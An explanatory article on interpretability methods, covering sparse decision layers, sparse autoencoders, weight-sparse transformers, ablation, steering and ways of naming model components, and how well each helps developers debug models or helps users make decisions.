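# Whether inspectable sparse features help people debug models and understand data

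## Sparse components, dense representations and what it means to help

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. People choose the data and the size of the network, but nobody writes the rules by which it sorts an image or continues a sentence, and the weights by themselves look like noise. Interpretability researchers try to work out those rules. Some build networks, or re-describe existing ones, so that only a few learned parts matter at a time, and show each part to a person as pictures, snippets of text or a short label. In principle, developers could then see why a model fails, and the people who rely on it could see when to overrule it. Whether either group benefits has to be tested, and the answer depends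 heavily on what counts as a benefit.

### From pixels to a decision

ResNet-50 is a widely used image classifier, usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A photograph goes in as a grid of colour values and passes through a stack of layers, each a set of units (also called neurons, or channels in image networks). A unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, typically replacing a negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation. In an image network, each unit repeats this at every position in the picture. At the end, the network averages the activations of each unit in the last layer over all positions, which gives one number per unit for each photograph. Units near the input tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, while units near the output tend to respond to textures,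 parts of objects and whole objects.

ResNet-50 ends up with 2,048 of these numbers. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, treat everything up to this point as a feature extractor and the one remaining step as a decision layer. That step is plain arithmetic. For the class "quill", say:

score for "quill" = constant + (weight 1 × activation 1) + (weight 2 × activation 2) + … + (weight 2,048 × activation 2,048)

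The network does the same sum for each of the other 999 classes, with different weights, and outputs the class with the highest score. Each product in the sum is one unit's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the score. This makes the decision layer an attractive place to look for reasons for the network's output, but it has about two million weights.

Language models are built from the same parts. They take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and their last step scores every possible next token. Most are transformers, which alternate layers that move information between tokens with layers of units much like the ones above.

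Here, a component is any learned part of a model that a person can inspect by itself. Some components are units, which are part of the original trained network. Others are latents, which are the numbers that a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network, computes from the original network's activations. A list of unit activations or latent values is a representation of the input. A representation is dense if most of its entries are non-zero and most contribute to the output, and sparse if only a few of its many entries are non-zero.

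### Three kinds of sparsity

The word "sparse" covers three different quantities, and a model can have one without the others.

Few components may be active on a given input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE with 4,096 latents to re-describe the activations of the 512 units in a small language model's single layer. The new description is eight times longer, but almost all of it is zero for any particular token, so a reader has only a handful of entries to look up.

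Sparsity can mean that only a few components count towards each decision. Wong and colleagues left the 2,048 units of ResNet-50 unchanged and refitted only the decision layer, using a statistical penalty (the elastic net) that drives most weights to exactly zero. With about 20 to 30 units per class, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 74.0 to 72.2 per cent. A photograph still activates as many units as before, but the score for each class depends on only a few of them. Because each class has its own set of units, the thousand classes together may still use a large part of the 2,048.

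A network can also be sparse in its weights, meaning that most of them are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code with only about one weight in a thousand non-zero, so that each unit connects to few others. They also limited activations, but more mildly, to one in four. Sparse weights let a person follow a computation from one component to the next. For example, one of these models needs only 12 components and 9 connections to decide whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. Across 20 hand-written tasks, such circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero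 weights can be interpreted individually. However, Gao and colleagues call the models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think them unlikely ever to match the leading ones.

### Why a dense representation is hard to read

The obvious shortcut with a dense decision layer is to inspect only the largest weights, and Wong and colleagues tested what this misses. They measured accuracy with only the ten highest-weighted units per class, then with all the units except those ten. They ran the same test with five units per class on a sentiment classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

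| Classifier | Decision layer | All units | Top units only | All but the top units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Sentiment | dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Sentiment | sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

In the sentiment rows, the dense classifier loses little accuracy without its five most heavily weighted units and performs poorly with only those five. Its evidence is spread over so many small contributions that studying a short list of units would not explain its predictions. On a ten-class scene classifier, by contrast, the top ten units of the dense layer kept all of its accuracy. But the remaining units still reached 81 per cent without them, so even there the short list gave only one of several sufficient explanations.

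The other obstacle is that many individual units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues mention a unit in InceptionV1, an older image network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A reader who sees a large contribution from the InceptionV1 unit cannot tell whether it responded to a cat or a car. A sparse decision layer does not solve this, because the few units it uses may themselves be polysemantic.

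### Superposition and the argument about it

Most of the work on SAEs grew out of an explanation called superposition. According to this explanation, a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction, which is a particular mixture of units, and letting the directions overlap. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Overlap causes interference, because reading one concept also picks up a little of any others with overlapping directions. If each concept is rare, concepts with overlapping directions seldom occur together, so the interference seldom matters.

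The smallest case has two concepts and a single unit. One concept pushes the unit's value up and the other pushes it down, so a positive value means the first concept and a negative value means the second. This scheme fails only when both occur at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows in general that, as the two concepts become rarer, a decoder that can set negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while a purely linear decoder always leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained. If trained networks work like this, we should expect polysemantic units, and an SAE is an attempt to separate the concepts that share them.

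*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) points to toy networks in which researchers have watched superposition form, so it can certainly happen. It is harder to establish in large models, because polysemantic units can have other causes. Two concepts may lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the units, so that both units respond to both concepts even though there is room for each concept to have its own unit. Random initialization may also attach two concepts to the same unit, and training may not separate them.

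Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemanticity when they trained models in which only one unit could be active at a time. This constraint rules out superposition, but the units were still polysemantic. The paper explains this with an example of one on-off unit and four equally common, mutually exclusive patterns, each followed by a different token. If the unit fires only for pattern A, the model predicts the next token perfectly after A and guesses among three tokens after the other patterns, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the unit fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training minimises loss, so it favours the unit that fires for two patterns.

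According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained model. The success of SAEs does not settle the question, because methods of this family can recover readable components even where there is no superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* withdrew an interpretation that Cammarata had helped establish. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car detector in InceptionV1 whose output seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog units, and this became the standard example of superposition in a real network. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network recovers the car signal from those units, and attributes InceptionV1's illegible units to architectural defects and weak tools. The essay presents its argument as a working hypothesis. Other 2026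 studies also find the native units of language models more readable than their reputation suggests. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes an intermediate position and expects superposition in the shared channel through which a transformer's layers communicate, but not in the units themselves.

If superposition is rare, developers can inspect units directly and skip the SAE, avoiding any errors it might introduce. This matters less for whether inspection helps people, because they work from a list of labeled components either way.

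### Changing a component to see what happens

Observing a component shows when it is active, but to learn what it does, researchers change its activation. In ablation, they set the activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and record how the output changes. In steering, they raise or lower the activation to push the output in a chosen direction.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six units in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open language model, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Ablating these units, by setting them to zero, changed the model's most likely continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". Over 8,000 texts ending in "an", the ablation shifted the predicted probabilities by a median Kullback–Leibler divergence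 of 4.99, where zero means no change. Ablating six random units barely changed most predictions.

The same study shows how ablation can mislead. In a follow-up on 100 texts, with nearly all the other units in those six layers switched off, removing any one of the six units had practically no effect, while removing a particular three raised the divergence to 2.20. Because the units can compensate for one another, a developer who ablated them one by one would have wrongly concluded that none of them mattered.

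In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model must go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They located small sets of units for the intermediate steps and changed the model's output by steering them. This shows that the units can influence the answer, but testing whether the model normally depends on them requires ablation.

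### Four meanings of "help"

Wong and colleagues describe model debugging as helping a model's designers uncover unexpected behaviour. Fixing the behaviour usually requires knowing its cause, so debugging here means finding both the behaviour and the cause. This is a task for developers, who have the weights, the training data and perhaps weeks to work. They ask about the model as a whole, for instance whether it relies on some irrelevant pattern across thousands of inputs. A user, such as a doctor with a scan and a suggested diagnosis, has a few minutes to decide whether to accept a single suggestion, and a catalogue of the model's components may be no use for that.

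Between them, these two people could benefit in four ways: naming a component consistently, predicting what the model will do, finding a real fault, or making a better decision. An experiment normally measures only one of these benefits, and its result does not by itself establish the others. Measuring any of them also requires a baseline, either a simpler method or no aid at all.

Consistent names are the easiest evidence to get and the weakest, because people are good at seeing themes. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which random mixtures of units showed coherent patterns in their top examples about as often as real units did. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. Random mixtures and untrained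 networks are therefore the natural baselines for naming. Even an accurate name won't help anyone predict what the network will do if the network doesn't use the component.

Researchers measure prediction with a simulation task, in which people try to work out a model's output, or a component's activation, from an explanation alone. In the version by Wong and colleagues, online workers saw visualisations of five units that a decision layer used for a class, along with their weights, but not the class name. They picked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63 per cent of the time with the sparse decision layer and 36 per cent with the dense one, where chance was 33 per cent. That is a large difference against a sensible baseline, but the task used typical photographs from the test set. Faults tend to show up on atypical ones, so a person could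 do well and never notice what is wrong with the model.

A suspected fault is real if the behaviour appears when someone tests for it. Gao and colleagues give a small but convincing example. One of their weight-sparse models decides how many brackets should close a nested list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. From the circuit, they predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Interpreting a circuit took a researcher about a day. A useful comparison would be with a developer who spends that day feeding the model odd inputs, since they might plausibly try longer and longer lists anyway.

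Better decisions are even harder to infer from the other outcomes, as *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed. A simulated AI, right three times out of four, judged from pictures of food whether a plate exceeded a given share of fat. It explained each answer with either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Participants who had to predict the AI's answer trusted and preferred the similar plates. Those who had to judge the food themselves with the AI's advice trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw the similar plates. So the first group's preference did not predict the second's, and the second group's trust and preference did not show which explanation helped them catch more mistakes.

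Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skim or ignore it. Their participants were online workers judging fat content, a very different setting from a hospital, but the suspicion applies at least as much to a busy doctor. The experiment on decisions also included people who had no AI and people who saw the AI's answer without an explanation. Without the group that saw only the answer, an experimenter could easily credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the advice. Results should also be compared with those of the AI working alone, because people and AI together often do worse than the AI by itself.

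## Making a model's components few enough to inspect

Developers can reduce the number of components to inspect in three main ways. They can refit a model's last layer so that it uses few units, describe the model's activations with few latents, or train a model with few connections from the start. These methods differ in the resources they require and in what the developer inspects. The first produces a modified model, the second an approximation of the original, and the third lets the developer inspect the original itself. A fault found in a modified or approximated model may not exist in the model that people use.

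### Refitting the decision layer

Wong and colleagues start from a trained network. They run the training images through it, record the activations that reach the decision layer, and replace that layer with a new one fitted to those activations. Refitting takes longer than deleting the old layer's small weights, but it adjusts the remaining weights to work without the others. Deletion alone would leave them at the values they had when all the weights were present.

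The fitting method, the elastic net, is easiest to follow for a model that predicts a single number y from the activations x. (For classes, the usual classification loss replaces the squared error.) After scaling each activation to mean zero and variance one, a solver looks for the weights β and the constant β₀ that minimise

1/(2N) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − xᵢ·β)² + λ · [ α · Σⱼ |βⱼ| + ½(1 − α) · Σⱼ βⱼ² ]

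where i runs over the N training examples and j over the units. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a charge for having weights at all, and λ sets how high the charge is. The setting α, between 0 and 1, divides it into two parts. The part with absolute values, called the L1 penalty, pushes small weights to exactly zero. The part with squares, the L2 penalty, shrinks weights without removing them, and it makes closely correlated units enter the model together. If two units both respond to feathers, the L1 penalty alone might keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily.

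Take two uncorrelated units whose weights would be 0.30 and 0.05 without any penalty, and set λ = 0.2 and α = 0.5. Because the units are uncorrelated, each weight has its own solution:

new weight = (old weight − λα) / (1 + λ(1 − α)), or zero if the old weight is smaller than λα

Here λα and λ(1 − α) are both 0.1. The larger weight becomes (0.30 − 0.10) / 1.10, or about 0.18. The smaller one is below 0.10 and becomes zero. Keeping it at 0.05 would have reduced the error term by only 0.00125 while adding about 0.005 to the penalty. Real activations are correlated, so the solver has to approach the answer in many small steps, applying the same shrink-or-remove rule after each one.

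Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the solver tries a whole series, called the regularisation path. It begins with a λ just high enough to remove every unit and lowers it step by step. For the two units above, still with α = 0.5, the path looks like this:

| λ | First weight | Second weight | Units in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 2 |
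| 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2 |

Wong and colleagues use 100 values of λ, the last a thousandth of the first, and start each fit from the previous solution. For ImageNet, which has over a million images, computing the whole path takes about six hours on one GPU. Units that enter the path earlier tend to be more useful for accuracy.

To pick one model from the path, they set aside a tenth of the training data, find the best accuracy any model on the path reaches on it, and take the sparsest model within 5 per cent of that. On ImageNet, this rule selects the sparse layer described in the previous section, which has 20 to 30 units per class and an accuracy of 72.24 per cent, against 74.03. The effect on accuracy varies considerably between tasks. A ten-class scene classifier fell from 83.3 to 77.4 per cent and a classifier of threatening comments from 77.5 to 69.0, while a classifier of insults improved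 from 72.7 to 77.1. The 5 per cent limit is only an illustration, and a team that needs higher accuracy can choose a stricter one and inspect more units.

Reading only the largest weights of a dense layer can mislead, so it is a poor substitute for making the layer sparse. In the previous section's comparison, the ten largest weights per class preserved nearly all of the sparse ImageNet layer's accuracy, but much less of the dense layer's. A weight in a dense layer may be large because of what many small weights add or cancel. In the dense version of the sentiment classifier, the second most prominent unit for positive sentiment responded to words with a negative meaning. Someone reading only the largest weights would take this for a bizarre error, but it may only mean that they looked at too few weights.

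The dense layer sometimes passes this test. In a wider ImageNet network, its top ten units alone reached 72.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.1 per cent for all its units. The sparse layer can also fail. In a network trained to resist deliberately misleading images, its top ten units reached 45.8 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent for all its units, and in a classifier of severely toxic comments its top five did no better than guessing. It is therefore safer to read every unit the sparse layer uses than only the top five or ten.

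The developer is inspecting a modified model. If the team deploys that model, which loses less than two points of accuracy on ImageNet, they run the same model they inspected. If they keep the original, they need to test every finding again on it. For example, when Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to comments, a classifier with a sparse layer changed its verdict from toxic to non-toxic in 74.4 per cent of cases. With its standard layer, the classifier had the same fault but less often, calling 62.2 per cent of the same altered comments non-toxic.

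### Rebuilding activations from a few latents

A sparse decision layer exposes only the last step of a network and uses the network's existing units, whether or not they are polysemantic. An SAE can work at any layer and creates new components. For example, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, apply an SAE to a classifier that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. At the layer they chose, the classifier represents each token by 768 activations. The SAE has 6,144 latents, eight times as many, but only eight can be active on any token.

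An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the 768 activations, subtracts a fixed offset and computes a weighted sum for each of the 6,144 latents, with different weights for each. It keeps the eight largest sums and sets the rest to zero. In the decoder, every latent has a direction, which is a list of 768 numbers. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active latent by the latent's value, adds up the eight results and puts the offset back. In symbols, for activations x, latents z and rebuilt activations x̂:

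z = keep the k largest entries of W_enc(x − b)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training adjusts the two weight matrices and the offset b to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂ over many tokens. It needs no labels and leaves the classifier's own weights unchanged. Without the limit of eight, infinitely many combinations of the 6,144 latents could rebuild the same 768 numbers, and training would not favor a readable one. Because of the limit, training favors latents that each represent a recurring pattern in the data. For instance, one latent in the news classifier is active on sports statistics.

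Earlier SAEs, including the one that Bricken and colleagues trained in 2023, have no fixed limit on the number of active latents. Their encoder sets negative sums to zero, and their training objective is the squared error plus an L1 penalty on the latents. The penalty also lowers the values of latents that should be active, just as the elastic net shrank a useful weight from 0.30 to 0.18. The SAE could avoid the penalty without becoming sparser by making all its latents tiny and its decoder directions correspondingly long. Developers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction.

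Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, popularised keeping the k largest latents instead. This avoids the shrinkage and lets developers set the sparsity directly rather than search for the penalty that produces it. However, it keeps the same number of latents for every token. Batch Top-k shares the total across a batch of tokens, so some can use more latents than others. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, JumpReLU gives the best reconstructions for a given sparsity but needs the most tuning, and better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful in later applications.

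Large SAEs also tend to lose capacity to dead latents, which stop activating during training. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 per cent of latents die. They cut this to 7 per cent in an SAE with 16 million latents by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones had missed. The number of latents in an SAE can therefore be much larger than the number that activate.

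### Reconstruction error, width and sparsity

The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly. The usual measure of the mismatch divides the squared error by the error from always outputting the average activations, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the average. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4 and fitted a formula that predicts this error from the number of latents and k. With k = 32, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for 131,000 latents and 0.30 for 16 million, and it never goes below 0.20 however many latents are added. Raising k to 128 lowers the error for 16 million latents to about 0.23.

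These numbers do not measure whether the missing part matters. To find out, researchers replace the real activations with the rebuilt ones and see how much worse the model predicts text. The result can look excellent or poor depending on the comparison. When Gao and colleagues inserted their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2 per cent of the performance that the model loses when all the activations at that point are set to zero. But zeroing them all wrecks the model, so almost anything looks good by comparison. By their preferred measure, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power, so the latents evidently missed a good deal of what GPT-4 had learned.

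A wider SAE has lower error and more specific latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how a latent that responds to every sense of "bank" may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks in a wider SAE. This is an improvement for most purposes. But a general latent can also stop activating on some of the cases it appears to cover. A latent for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a latent for that particular word activates instead, so a person who relied on the general latent to find S words would miss "short". A wider SAE also gives people more latents to search through. The best width depends on how fine a distinction the developer cares about, and larger models need wider SAEs to reach the same error.

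Setting k too low leaves fewer active latents to read but can make them mix concepts. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 50 known concepts, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with 11 active latents recovered the concepts. One with only five mixed them, because a latent that combines parts of several correlated concepts reduces the error more than a latent for a single concept. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct latents and the same limit of five, so choosing between the two by reconstruction error would select the wrong one.

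If two concepts rarely occur together, the latent for one also picks up a negative amount of the other, so a latent for French poetry might contain a little "not Harry Potter". Too large a k also causes mixing, but in these experiments it left many latents intact, whereas too small a k affected all of them. Starting with a large k and lowering it during training worked, but an SAE that started with too small a k kept many of its wrong latents even after k was corrected.

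In two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with about 200 active latents per token did best at sorting texts by known properties. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100. However, looking up 200 latents for a token is much harder than looking up eight. Gao and colleagues had already found the same trade-off. With more active latents, the latents captured known concepts better, but short patterns of tokens explained them less well. The news classifier is a much more specialised model, so 200 is not necessarily the right number for it. Still, some people who tried it found latents they could not interpret, and Kerrigan and colleagues suggest experimenting with both the width and the sparsity.

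*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason not to judge an SAE by its reconstruction error. It compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values. Substituting the frozen versions' output into a language model harmed its predictions only modestly more than substituting the ordinary SAEs' output. Another version, whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points, came close to a fully trained SAE with an L1 penalty and sometimes beat it. Random directions presumably do not represent the model's concepts, so an SAE can have a low error even if its latents mean very little. The latents are also not final, because training the same SAE again from a different random start can yield substantially different ones.

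An SAE gives the developer an approximate description of the original model. The news classifier still computes its predictions from its own 768 activations, and the SAE runs alongside it. The description may leave out the cause of a fault, if that cause is in the part of the activations that the latents fail to rebuild. It may also divide the activations in a way that the model does not use. If a developer searches the latents and finds no fault, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

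### Training with few connections

The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem because their components are readable enough to inspect without an SAE. After each training step, the training procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually reduces the number it keeps over the first half of training.

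A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability. If the model's overall size stays fixed, setting more of its weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

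Even a weight-sparse model has far too many components to inspect one by one, so the researchers pick a task and look for the smallest circuit that can do it. An optimisation procedure ablates as many components as it can, fixing each at its average activation, while the model still does the task well. The researchers then check that the circuit can perform the task alone and that the model fails at the task without the circuit.

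The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark works in two steps. First, one unit detects opening quotation marks, and another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Then an attention head, a part that moves information between tokens, uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the other unit's value to the end of the string. The circuit's components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have worked out this circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about the circuit that counts brackets, whose six main components alone have 283 connections.

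Individual weights are also easier to interpret in weight-sparse transformers. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* applies the same tests to these models and to Pythia-70m, a small dense language model, and finds far fewer interpretable weights in Pythia-70m.

The developer can now read the original model, but that model was built to be readable and is much weaker than the models people use. The circuit also differs somewhat from the original, because turning off most of a model changes what the remaining parts do. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. The weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But Drori also searched for a circuit that predicts "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, in sentences where the natural next word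 would be "he" or "she". The model had no reason to contain such a circuit, yet the procedure found one with about 30 components that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The circuit for the real pronoun task needed about ten components.

In another test, each sentence named two people and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where a circuit can succeed either by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Many of the circuits used the second method, so they failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model cannot have relied on that method, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent on those same-gender sentences.

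Drori blames the procedure for extracting circuits rather than weight-sparse training, and notes that most of these tests replaced components with zeros instead of averages, which may have made the problem worse. The remedy is to test the circuit's predictions on the whole model. Gao and colleagues did this with their bracket counter, and the full model made the predicted mistake on long lists. That result holds even if they extracted the circuit crudely.

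To study ordinary dense models, Gao and colleagues also trained a weight-sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. They changed the component in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, translated the change and applied it to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The same method had a weaker effect when they tried it on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They call these results preliminary. A bridged sparse model is a substitute for the dense one, so people who use it to study the dense model face the same uncertainty as people who use an SAE.

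### When a substitute is good enough

Running a model with substitutes in place of its original parts shows most clearly how much the substitutes differ from the original. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of a layer of units from its input, using a few active latents. Researchers can replace every such layer in a language model with transcoders and run the resulting model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites an experiment on an 18-layer transformer in which the replacement predicted the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the texts.

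For a single text, researchers can make the predictions of the model with transcoders match the original model's exactly. They reuse the original model's attention patterns and internal scaling factors from that text, and add back the transcoders' errors at each layer. This helps them trace how the model processed the text, but the match is no evidence that the latents explain that processing, because much of the prediction may come from the corrections. Researchers also have to repeat the procedure for each new text.

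A substitute is good enough for suggesting hypotheses that the developer can check on the original model. If a latent in the news classifier suggests that sports statistics make the classifier more likely to label an article "sports", the developer can add some to a business article and run the original classifier on it. A substitute can't show that the model never relies on something, because a counterexample might lie in the part of the model that the substitute leaves out.

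As a rough guide, the sparse decision layer suits a classifier when the developer wants to know which units count towards each class, has the training data and can spare a few hours of computing. It is the only one of these methods that produces a model the team could deploy in place of the original with little loss of accuracy. An SAE suits an existing model when the developer doesn't yet know what to look for. If they can name the concept in advance, *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends collecting labelled examples and training a small classifier on the activations, which is more direct and may be more reliable. Weight-sparse training suits researchers who want to follow a whole computation and can accept a small model.

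Developers have good reason to inspect a model's existing units before training an SAE. Arora and colleagues found that the units of language models describe computations as sparsely as SAE latents do. Where that holds, a developer can read a short list of components from the original model, with no reconstruction error, and use an SAE only for layers whose units are too polysemantic to name.

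## Naming a component from the examples that activate it

A short list of components is useful only if the developer can tell what each one responds to, but each is initially labeled only with a number. To name a component, people usually run the model over a large body of text, record the component's activation at every token, read the passages where it was highest, and guess a name from those examples. Much of the evidence that sparse components are easier to understand than dense ones comes from experiments in which people made such guesses.

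### One latent on the screen

Developers collect the examples on a page called a dashboard. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at several points in every layer of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and made dashboards for the SAEs' latents. They also used the model's activations to classify short biographies as those of professors or nurses. Latent 22,029 in one of the SAEs was among those with a large effect on the classifier.

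A dashboard begins with the tokens on which the latent was most active. For latent 22,029, these are words that refer to women. The dashboard then lists the tokens whose predicted probability changed most when the researchers ablated the latent. Latent 22,029 makes "husband" and "née" more likely. Below this list, the dashboard shows passages, in this case biographies of women, with a darker blue background on tokens where the latent was more active. At the bottom of the page, the reader writes a description of the latent and rates from 0 to 100 how interpretable it is and how complex its meaning is.

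The shading matters because a biography of a female nurse contains words about both nursing and women. Another latent in the same classifier, number 31,098, activates on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). Someone who read the passages for the two latents without shading could easily confuse them. Marks and colleagues needed to tell them apart because they wanted the classifier to use profession and ignore gender.

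People also make mistakes when they name latents from shaded examples. Marks and colleagues noticed that their readers tended to name the topic of the passages and overlook the grammar, for instance by writing "text about politics" for a latent that responds to plural nouns.

The list of affected words shows what the model does when the component is active. Producing it by ablation requires running the model again for every component. A unit or latent always adds the same vector to the model's shared channel, multiplied by its activation, so developers can instead apply the model's last step to that vector and see which tokens it makes more likely. This takes less compute but ignores what later layers do with the vector, so it works best for components near the output.

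A component's output sometimes explains why it activates on inputs that seem unrelated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both in a text about a password-cracking program and in one about the writer of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the unit promotes the token "John". An automated description of the unit's inputs does not mention John. The unit promotes "John" only when its activation is negative. Units in many recent language models can take large positive or negative values, so a dashboard that shows only the highest activations would omit this unit's role.

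### Word clouds and LIME

In classifiers that read whole sentences, a unit may have only one activation per sentence, so individual words can't be shaded by their activation. For their sentiment and toxicity classifiers, Wong and colleagues instead used LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. LIME estimates how much each word in a sentence contributes to a number that a model computes. That number is usually the model's final output, but LIME works equally well on the activation of a single unit.

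LIME takes one sentence, makes many copies of it with randomly chosen words deleted, runs the network on each copy and records the activation. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the activation from which words are present, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its estimated contribution to the activation.

Suppose a review contains "dull but charming", and a unit has these activations on four copies that differ only in two words:

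| Words present | Activation |
|---|---|
| "dull" and "charming" | 3.0 |
| "dull" | 3.4 |
| "charming" | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.4 |

If the copies count equally, the coefficient for "dull" is the average activation with the word minus the average without it, or 3.2 − 0.3 = 2.9. For "charming" it is 1.6 − 1.9 = −0.3. Repeating this over many sentences gives a list of words for the unit, and a word cloud shows the words with the largest coefficients in the largest letters. A reader who sees "dull", "boring" and "tedious" can easily name the unit.

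Word clouds are quick to read, but they lose the context. For example, a unit might have an activation of 3 when a sentence contains "not good" and zero when either word is missing. Splitting the activation equally gives "not" and "good" a coefficient of 1.5 each, as if each word added that much by itself. The cloud would show both words, and a reader might well conclude that the unit responds to praise.

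### Labels written by a language model

Nobody can read a dashboard for every component. Even for a tiny model like Pythia-70m, each SAE has about 33,000 latents. Developers therefore give a language model the examples that activate a component most strongly, with the activations marked, and ask it for a short label. They score the label with a simulation task in which a second language model takes the place of the person. This model is given the label, but has not seen the activations, and predicts the activation on each token of some new text.

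Arora and colleagues used labels for Llama 3.1 8B that came from a version of this procedure. A language model proposed 20 descriptions for each unit, and a simulator trained for the purpose picked the one that best predicted the real activations. One unit was labeled "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". In the researchers' city-to-capital task, steering this one unit changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. The label was therefore about right, but it only describes when the unit is active, so readers have to infer that the unit makes the model name a capital.

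According to *NeuronScope* (2026), forcing a single description onto a polysemantic unit produces vague generalisations that miss its actual activation patterns. The framework uses several language-model agents to explain each unit and repeatedly revises the explanations based on the unit's activations.

Early scores were low. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote labels for all of the roughly 307,000 units in GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the labels, or 1.7 per cent, accounted for more than half of the variation in their unit's activation. These scores depended on GPT-4, the examples it saw and the format of its answers as much as on the units, though many people took them as a measurement of the units. A low score alone doesn't show which of these factors caused it.

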